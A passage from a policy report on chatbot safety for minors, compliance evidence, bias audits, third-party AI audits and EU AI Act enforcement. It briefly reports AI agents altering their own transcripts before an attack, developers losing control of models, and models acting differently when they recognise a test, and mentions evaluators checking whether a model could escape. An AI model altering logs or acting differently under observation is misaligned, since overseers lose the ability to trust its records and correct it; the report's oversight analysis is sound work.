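The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten therapy and companion bots in 2025 by posing as three troubled teenagers who proposed harmful ideas, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals, and none of the ten opposed every idea. A crisis protocol would not catch most of these failures, because a teenager can seek approval for a bad plan without mentioning suicide.

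In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about subjects including self-harm and eating disorders. It then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and classed 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses as harmful. That percentage is weaker evidence of what children see than the account tests, because the developer interface lacks some of the consumer app's protections.

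Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. The gap between companion chatbots and general assistants may persist if small companion companies still have no safety staff.

### Long conversations

Chatbot safeguards can weaken as a conversation continues. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its rules.

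That October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 91 per cent of the time in a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. It also estimated that the new model remained over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote and marked these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than a test by outsiders.

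Longer conversations give a safeguard more chances to fail, even if the model does not get worse, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that something will get past an image filter. If failures are independent, a safeguard that works on 99 per cent of risky messages has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 of them.

McBain's test could not measure either effect, because it used single questions. To learn how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager, an evaluator has to simulate conversations of realistic length and, if the chatbot remembers earlier chats, users who return the next day.

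### Reminders and time limits

California's SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires companies to notify users of all ages that the chatbot is an AI, daily or every three hours during continuing use, according to the law firm Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A child who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening might never see California's reminder to take a break.

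SB 1119 goes further by requiring time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the law.

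The June version of California's SB 1119 limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours per day, and only a parent could change these settings (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also required a risk assessment and yearly independent audits, and banned "excessively sycophantic" responses, which flatter users enough to impair their judgement. Legislators amended the bill again in August.

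The June text addressed the commercial incentive to make chatbots flattering, which a reminder does not change. The committee cites a study by Stanford researchers in which chatbots validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them more, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to competitors.

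Britain will require breaks from chatbots for under-18s but has not decided how long or frequent they should be. The government's pilots with about 300 teenagers found that limiting social media helped sleep and concentration, but this is only indirect evidence about chatbots. A forced break could interrupt a teenager who is discussing suicide, so the final rules should let the chatbot finish directing them to help before it locks them out.

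### Checking users' ages

California's SB 243 gives minors extra protection only if the company "knows" their age, so a company that never asks may owe fewer duties than one that checks carefully. Asking users for a birth date does little to solve this. In research that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites, 13 per cent of British children aged 9 to 16 said they had entered a false one to get past an age check.

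Stronger checks use an identity document or estimate age from a face. Adults also have to prove their age, and some will not want a companion app to hold such data alongside their private conversations. Britain's data protection regulator reviewed 14 age-check providers and concluded that verification is possible without threatening privacy (Smalley (2026), in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). For example, an outside provider can tell the chatbot company only whether the user is over 18. The Australian codes do not require companies to share user information with the government.

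Effective age checks can also send children to other services. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025, smaller developers advertised to the displaced teenagers, and their services were generally far less safe, according to the law firm CMS. This is a good reason to include small services in the rules, but a weaker reason to oppose age checks, because regulators can also act against the new services.

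### Duties set by lawsuits

Courts can also set duties for chatbot companies. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that the company used addictive design features and inappropriate material to attract her son, and that the chatbot encouraged him moments before his death. The company pointed to its safety features and argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court ruled on what safeguards the company owed.

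Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its reply that November, the company denied causing his death, said he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is correct, the case shows why referral counts are poor evidence of protection, since a company could report every referral under SB 243 even though the user remained in danger.

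On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June.

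OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. It also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, so they do not need a statute about chatbots. They can argue that OpenAI misled customers by calling an unsafe product safe, and they are asking the courts to order tougher safeguards (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). Such an order could be more detailed than SB 243 and based on internal documents that legislators never saw. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the eight courts could issue different orders. A claim based on misleading statements also gives companies a reason to promise less, which would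 not make chatbots safer.

### Privacy and access to help

Alerting parents could save a child's life, but false alarms may be common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to one million teenagers, there would be 1,500 cases a week, and a detector that found 95 per cent of them would find 1,425.

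| Share of other users wrongly flagged | False alerts per week | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 59% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 93% |

A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only shows a hotline number, but an alert to parents can reveal a teenager's sexuality or expose a child to an abusive parent. Companies should offer help at the first plausible sign of distress and alert parents only on much stronger evidence. The June text of SB 1119 did not distinguish harms by severity, and required an alert for a "substantial risk" of harms that included financial loss and breaches of privacy. It limited alerts to cases where the child's account was linked to a parent's, and required companies to warn the child beforehand.

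That text also tried to protect privacy by requiring that conversations be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Deletion limits what a hacker or advertiser could obtain, but it also makes it harder to notice that a child has become steadily more desperate over several weeks, and it might leave a bereaved family without evidence. A company could reduce this conflict by keeping conversations flagged for serious risk longer, under strict access controls.

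The strictest option is to keep children off chatbots. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have banned offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms (California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025)). Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that its broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these tools at all. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a general-purpose chatbot will never produce a harmful answer.

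Some young people also find it easier to confide in a chatbot because they do not expect it to judge them. In the British government's consultation, 18 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 21 said that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. If a chatbot ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, those users may lose the only place they have talked about it. Under a better protocol, the chatbot would keep talking, refuse to give any information about suicide methods and help the person contact someone they trust.

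## What counts as proof of compliance

A chatbot company can show an authority its crisis protocol, but this proves only that the company has one. To find out whether the protocol works, the authority needs other evidence. AI laws and codes rely mainly on these kinds:

| Evidence | Who writes it | Who sees it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Provider | Authorities on request, and any notified body | How the provider built and tested the system | Whether the account is true |
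| Test report | Developer or outside tester | Usually authorities only | Results on the questions asked | Results on other questions |
| Logs | Software, automatically | Provider, deployer and authorities on request | What the system did | Whether its output was right |
| Model Report | Developer | AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Why the developer judged the risk acceptable | Whether its limits are strict enough |
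| Published framework | Developer | Everyone | What the developer promised | Whether it kept the promise |
| Certificate under a standard | Certification body | Customers and authorities | That the company followed set procedures when checked | Whether a particular product is safe |
| Outside audit | Auditor | Depends on the law | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Anything the auditor could not see |
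| Safety case | Developer | Regulators or auditors | How the evidence is meant to show that a system is safe enough | Dangers the developer overlooked |

### The technical file and the logs

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation before sale. The documentation must cover the system's purpose and version, its design, the origin of its training data, human oversight, risk management, tests, planned changes and the monitoring plan.

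A good compliance file lets an inspector trace a claim back to its source. If a firm declares that its CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified applicants, the file should describe the 3,000 applications used in the test and how recruiters judged them, and it should include a signed report. If that report covers version 2.1 and the firm sells version 2.3, the firm has to explain why the result still applies.

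Checks like this expose contradictions, but a provider can write a file that is consistent and still false. It could, for example, choose an error limit after seeing the results and backdate it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. As a simple safeguard, the provider could send the authority a digital fingerprint of its test plan before the test, though the Act does not require this. The fingerprint would not reveal the plan, but any later change to the plan would produce a different fingerprint.

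Logs are harder to fabricate afterwards, especially if the customer holds a copy. They are weaker evidence when an AI agent can alter them, and OpenAI's agents altered some of their transcripts before the Hugging Face attack. Separate software that the agent cannot access should therefore write the log.

### The presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which matters most in a dispute. Suppose an authority suspects that a CV-screening tool is easy to manipulate. If the provider has followed a cited cybersecurity standard, the authority must show that the tool breaks the law anyway or that the provider did not actually follow the standard. It could do this by hiding instructions in a few test CVs and recording what the tool does.

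Under Annex IV, a firm that does not apply harmonised standards must describe in its file, in detail, how it meets each requirement and list any other technical standards it used. If the Commission has issued common specifications and the firm departs from them, it must show that its method is at least equivalent. Only the quality management standard was in effect by December 2026, so providers currently have to prove compliance with all other requirements this way.

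Many companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but these do not bring the presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks but, like compliance with EN 18286, it is poor evidence about any one product.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a recognised way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption that they comply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that developers that have not signed carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. A developer that uses no outside evaluators, for example, would have to explain how its internal testing achieves the same result.

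### Safety cases and Model Reports

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that its release does not create an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. The developer could support this by arguing that the model cannot take over a well-defended network, and that the developer's monitoring would stop a criminal who tried to use it for that. Tests on simulated networks would support the first argument, and staged attacks would support the second. The developer also writes down its assumptions, such as that users cannot obtain the weights. If someone steals the weights, it is then clear that the argument about monitoring no longer holds.

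The writer of a safety case may collect evidence for a conclusion already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore ask someone outside the project to look for ways the argument could fail.

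Under the EU Code, a developer must explain in its Model Report why it accepts the risk, so the AI Office can challenge particular steps in that reasoning. But the report is the developer's own account, so the AI Office would need its own tests, or an outside evaluator's, to confirm the results.

Readers can find possible breaches by comparing a developer's published framework with these reports, even without access to the model. For example, a developer may have promised expert testing before every release but reported only an automated quiz.

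### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give a chatbot 300 randomly chosen messages from users in distress, and it handles all of them correctly. The formula from the network-takeover test gives the chance of this result as (1 − p)^300, where p is now the true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

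The test therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A chatbot with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
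| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how many people use the product. If 100,000 users a week sent such messages, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a week.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers wrote 30 messages and reworded each one ten times, the chatbot might treat all ten versions alike. The test would then provide closer to 30 independent trials' worth of evidence than 300.

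As with China's scored test, an authority also needs to know how many tests the company ran. If a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the company runs ten tests of 300 prompts each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one test will show no failures.

### When a good score misleads

The calculation applies only to the kind of question the testers sampled. Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's users write in English, where it fails 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rest use languages in which it fails 10 per cent of the time. The chatbot's overall failure rate is about 2 per cent, yet it would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 English trials without a failure.

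Developers can also make a test less reliable by tuning a system to it. The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, distinguishes validation data, which developers use to tune a system, from testing data, which they use for an "independent evaluation". If the CV-screening firm keeps adjusting its tool until the tool does well on the same 3,000 applications, the final score on them is no longer independent evidence.

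Even fresh questions may measure the wrong thing. A model could do well on a quiz about hacking but be unable to break into a network, or the reverse. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is notoriously difficult, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities only because the testers failed to draw out what it can do, so they should report how hard they tried and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If doubling the number of attempts also doubled the success rate, the testers had probably not reached the model's limit.

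An authority may be unable to repeat a test because the company has since changed or retired the model, so it should ask for the exact model version, settings, questions, marking rules and full transcripts. Officials can re-mark the answers from the transcripts, but they need the original model to check whether it would give the same answers again.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to whoever they believe is asking, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

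### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to examine how a compulsory audit works in practice. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

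The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30 per cent) and 75 of 300 women (25 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 25 / 30, or about 0.83. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

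The ratio does not cover age, so it would miss the CV-screening tool's high error rate for applicants over 50. It also does not measure whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually get a ratio close to 1 if the groups were large.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer largely decides whether the law covers its tool. A company may need an audit only if it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, so two companies using the same software can have different obligations. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

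Almost all the ratios in those reports were above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but employers with bad results may also have kept them private. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, publishing evidence of bias could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

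In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

They also found that 83 per cent of audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 60 people of unknown sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 75 / 360, or 21 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.69. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

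Some audits provided almost no information about real hiring. The law allows invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of audit reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. An employer can also rely on pooled data from other companies that use the same tool, even if little or none of the data comes from its own applicants.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to attribute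 to a few borderline cases. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the right department.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to investigate every potential violation. Their firm carries out bias audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

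Local Law 144 has made some information public that would otherwise have stayed private, but the published audits do not show whether hiring has become fairer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the rules leave open how auditors access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. A better law would settle these points and require employers to send every audit, including unfavourable ones, to a public register. Employers would also have to declare which tools they use and why they think a tool is exempt.

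### Proposals for independent verification

Several American states now want outsiders to check the developers of the most capable models. Illinois was the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

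The Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must send the auditor's report to the state and publish a redacted version within 30 days. The audit is much better evidence than the developer's word. But a developer with lax thresholds could still pass, as it could under New York's proposal for a yearly verifier.

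California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If a model later causes harm and someone sues, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This rule is sensible because treating an audit as a complete defence would encourage developers to look for the most lenient auditor. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

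OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require outside safety reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. New York City's experience is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

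The amount of work behind an audit can vary greatly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks, with access to several versions of the model and a little internal information. More thorough audits take months and draw on staff interviews and internal documents such as unredacted safety cases. At the highest level, auditors monitor the company continuously and look for active deception. Stating the level would help readers avoid treating a short review of one system as proof that the whole company is well run.

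Cost is a real objection, especially for small developers. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. That is 0.08 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, though staff time would add to this. Most non-profit evaluators could not easily pay that much themselves. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, so METR depended on the company it was investigating.

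Secrecy is harder to deal with, because auditors may need to see model weights, incident reports and unreleased products that competitors or hostile governments would also want. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive details but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

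Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. He also thinks evaluators who share an office and social life with staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he wants auditors to have more access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none, and this conflicts to some extent with keeping auditors independent of staff. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk that friendship affects their judgement, and giving the authority an unredacted report would let officials check whether each redaction was justified.

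The company's choice of auditor may matter even more than what it redacts. SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but bans fees that depend on the result. An auditor still has a commercial reason to be lenient, as a notified body does. The Transparency Coalition points to financial auditing, where a single fraud can destroy an auditor's reputation, as it did for Arthur Andersen after the energy company Enron collapsed. But Andersen had approved Enron's accounts for years, so the threat to its reputation did not prevent the failure.

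One alternative is to use assessors whom developers do not pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, and argues that the extra cost would be manageable because they already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres would be independent of developers but not of the government, so they would be less suited to judging whether officials had treated a company unfairly.

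A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, offers stronger evidence about how payment affects auditors' reports. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

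A state could use the same method for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney dust, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The authority could still have a second team rerun a random selection of tests and regrade the transcripts.

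## How authorities check and enforce the duties

An outside auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show, but a public authority may be able to demand the rest. The European Commission can compel evidence from developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, take a model off the market. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

### Who investigates which product

Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes EU enforcement as a "hybrid" of national and central supervision. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, may enforce the duties for general-purpose models, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. The authority responsible for a finished product often depends on who made the model inside it.

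OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office alone supervises ChatGPT. The CV-screening tool runs on another company's model, so a national market surveillance authority supervises the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, national authorities supervise some AI systems even if one company makes both the system and its model, including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

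If a national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model inside a high-risk tool, it can ask the AI Office. The Office must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. If the authority suspects that a product under the AI Office's supervision breaks the law, it may have to wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will act.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises when it investigates a product, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The articles on models do not mention such inspections, so the AI Office has to request the documents or access it wants when it investigates a model.

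### From a complaint to a formal request

A software firm that builds on another developer's AI model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It might do so if the developer told the AI Office that its new model could not take over a company network, and the firm found that it could. The developer's staff can report concerns through a confidential whistleblower tool.

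The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Enforcement of the EU's AI Act normally starts with talks between the European Commission and the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official guidance page, describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice. They can fix a misunderstanding quickly, but outsiders cannot tell what a company promised or whether it kept its word.

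If talks are not enough, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. In this example, the AI Office might ask for the full transcripts of every network test. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

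The AI Office has to know what to ask for. A company that ran ten tests and reported only the best one could truthfully answer a question about that test without disclosing the other nine, so a good request would cover every test the company ran. An employee's tip could be especially valuable in revealing unreported tests.

### Getting inside the model

The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

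*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the kinds of access the European Commission can demand. The uses in the right-hand column are examples.

| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| A connection for sending questions automatically (an API) | Repeat the developer's tests with new questions |
| Internal access | Test a version without the usual safeguards |
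| Source code | Look for faults in the testing software |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| The servers that host the model | Check whether someone could steal the model or whether it could escape |
| The model's internal state while it runs | Look for signs that the model recognises a test |

Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. A test that needs thousands of attempts could take months on a slow connection.

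The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. This stops the developer from learning the questions and training the model to answer them, but it also stops the developer from using its own logs to find the evaluators' mistakes. The Commission should therefore keep full transcripts and share them with the developer after the evaluation.

### Choosing the experts

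The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

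A recent contract with an AI developer does not automatically exclude an expert from the European Commission's panel. An automatic ban would be simpler but might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such experience is useful, but it is also a reason to check for conflicts of interest.

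Experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security procedures, which the Commission checks before appointing them. The weights need the most protection because anyone who stole them could copy and run the model. The regulation allows experts to work on the developer's own servers, which would usually be safer than sending them the weights.

### Findings, reply and decision

The Commission can request information and test a model before it formally opens proceedings. Opening proceedings means it is considering a fine, but not that it has found a breach.

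The Commission can act even earlier if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the available evidence suggests a breach. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court because it appears in the implementing regulation, and the articles on which that regulation is based authorise only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model.

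Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. The reply is limited to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words, not counting supporting evidence, so the deadline is likely to be a bigger problem than the page limit.

The developer also gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, and they may not show it to the developer. This protects, for example, a software firm that complained. But the developer's engineers, who may be best able to spot a mistake in a test, might see only a redacted version. The outside experts have one week to request a version they can share.

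The Commission can then fine the developer if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, Christoph calculates.

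The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent for these failures, but that figure applies to misleading information about AI systems, not models. The higher maximum is sensible, because a developer could otherwise save money by hiding a serious breach.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

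### Restricting or changing a model

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can tell it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require new safeguards. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but it does not mention Article 55, which covers risk evaluations. If a developer skips adversarial testing, the Commission can fine the developer or test the model itself, but Article 93 does not expressly let it order the missing tests. The developer would probably run them anyway to avoid a fine or a ban.

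A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model, since other people would keep their copies.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests by 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

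Most of the more than 30 companies that received requests probably did not have to answer questions about dangerous abilities. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises Euractiv's reporting, those requests concerned copyright. Selected developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about how they prevent theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up those evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release.

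The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Stanciuc dates these requests to October. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but the exemption for research before release is a serious obstacle to that argument.

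A fine could take years. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened this winter would end around the start of 2029, long after both companies had replaced the models involved. Interim measures and binding commitments could reduce the danger much sooner.

Officials told Tech Policy Press that they wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers firmly. Starting with questions is reasonable when both the law and the technology are new. But if the Commission settles these cases in private, other developers will not learn what it expects of them, so it should at least publish any commitments that providers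 make.

### Staff, skill and distance

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be 78. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The July amendments also gave the AI Office many more products to supervise. The office can probably investigate a few companies thoroughly, but it would struggle to test every important model.

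Enforcement is also harder because the leading developers keep their models and most of their staff outside the EU. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, so companies that earn a lot there have much more reason to cooperate than those that have not launched there.

The United States could also prevent a willing company from cooperating, as its June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. If it imposed such controls during an EU evaluation, the developer would have to disobey one government or the other. The Commission could fine the developer, but the fine would not give evaluators access to the model.

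National authorities are less prepared. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 EU member states had designated both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve notified bodies by 17 June 2026. Twelve had done so in part, and six had designated neither. More states may have made designations since then.

These national authorities have strong powers on paper. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can demand documentation, datasets and source code, monitor products remotely and accept complaints from anyone. In a country without an authority, a rejected job applicant has no national body to send such a complaint to.

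### Inspection campaigns in China and a grace period in South Korea

Chinese authorities often enforce the rules through campaigns, in which they check many products for the same problems over a few months. In June 2025 the internet regulator announced that the first stage of one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents.

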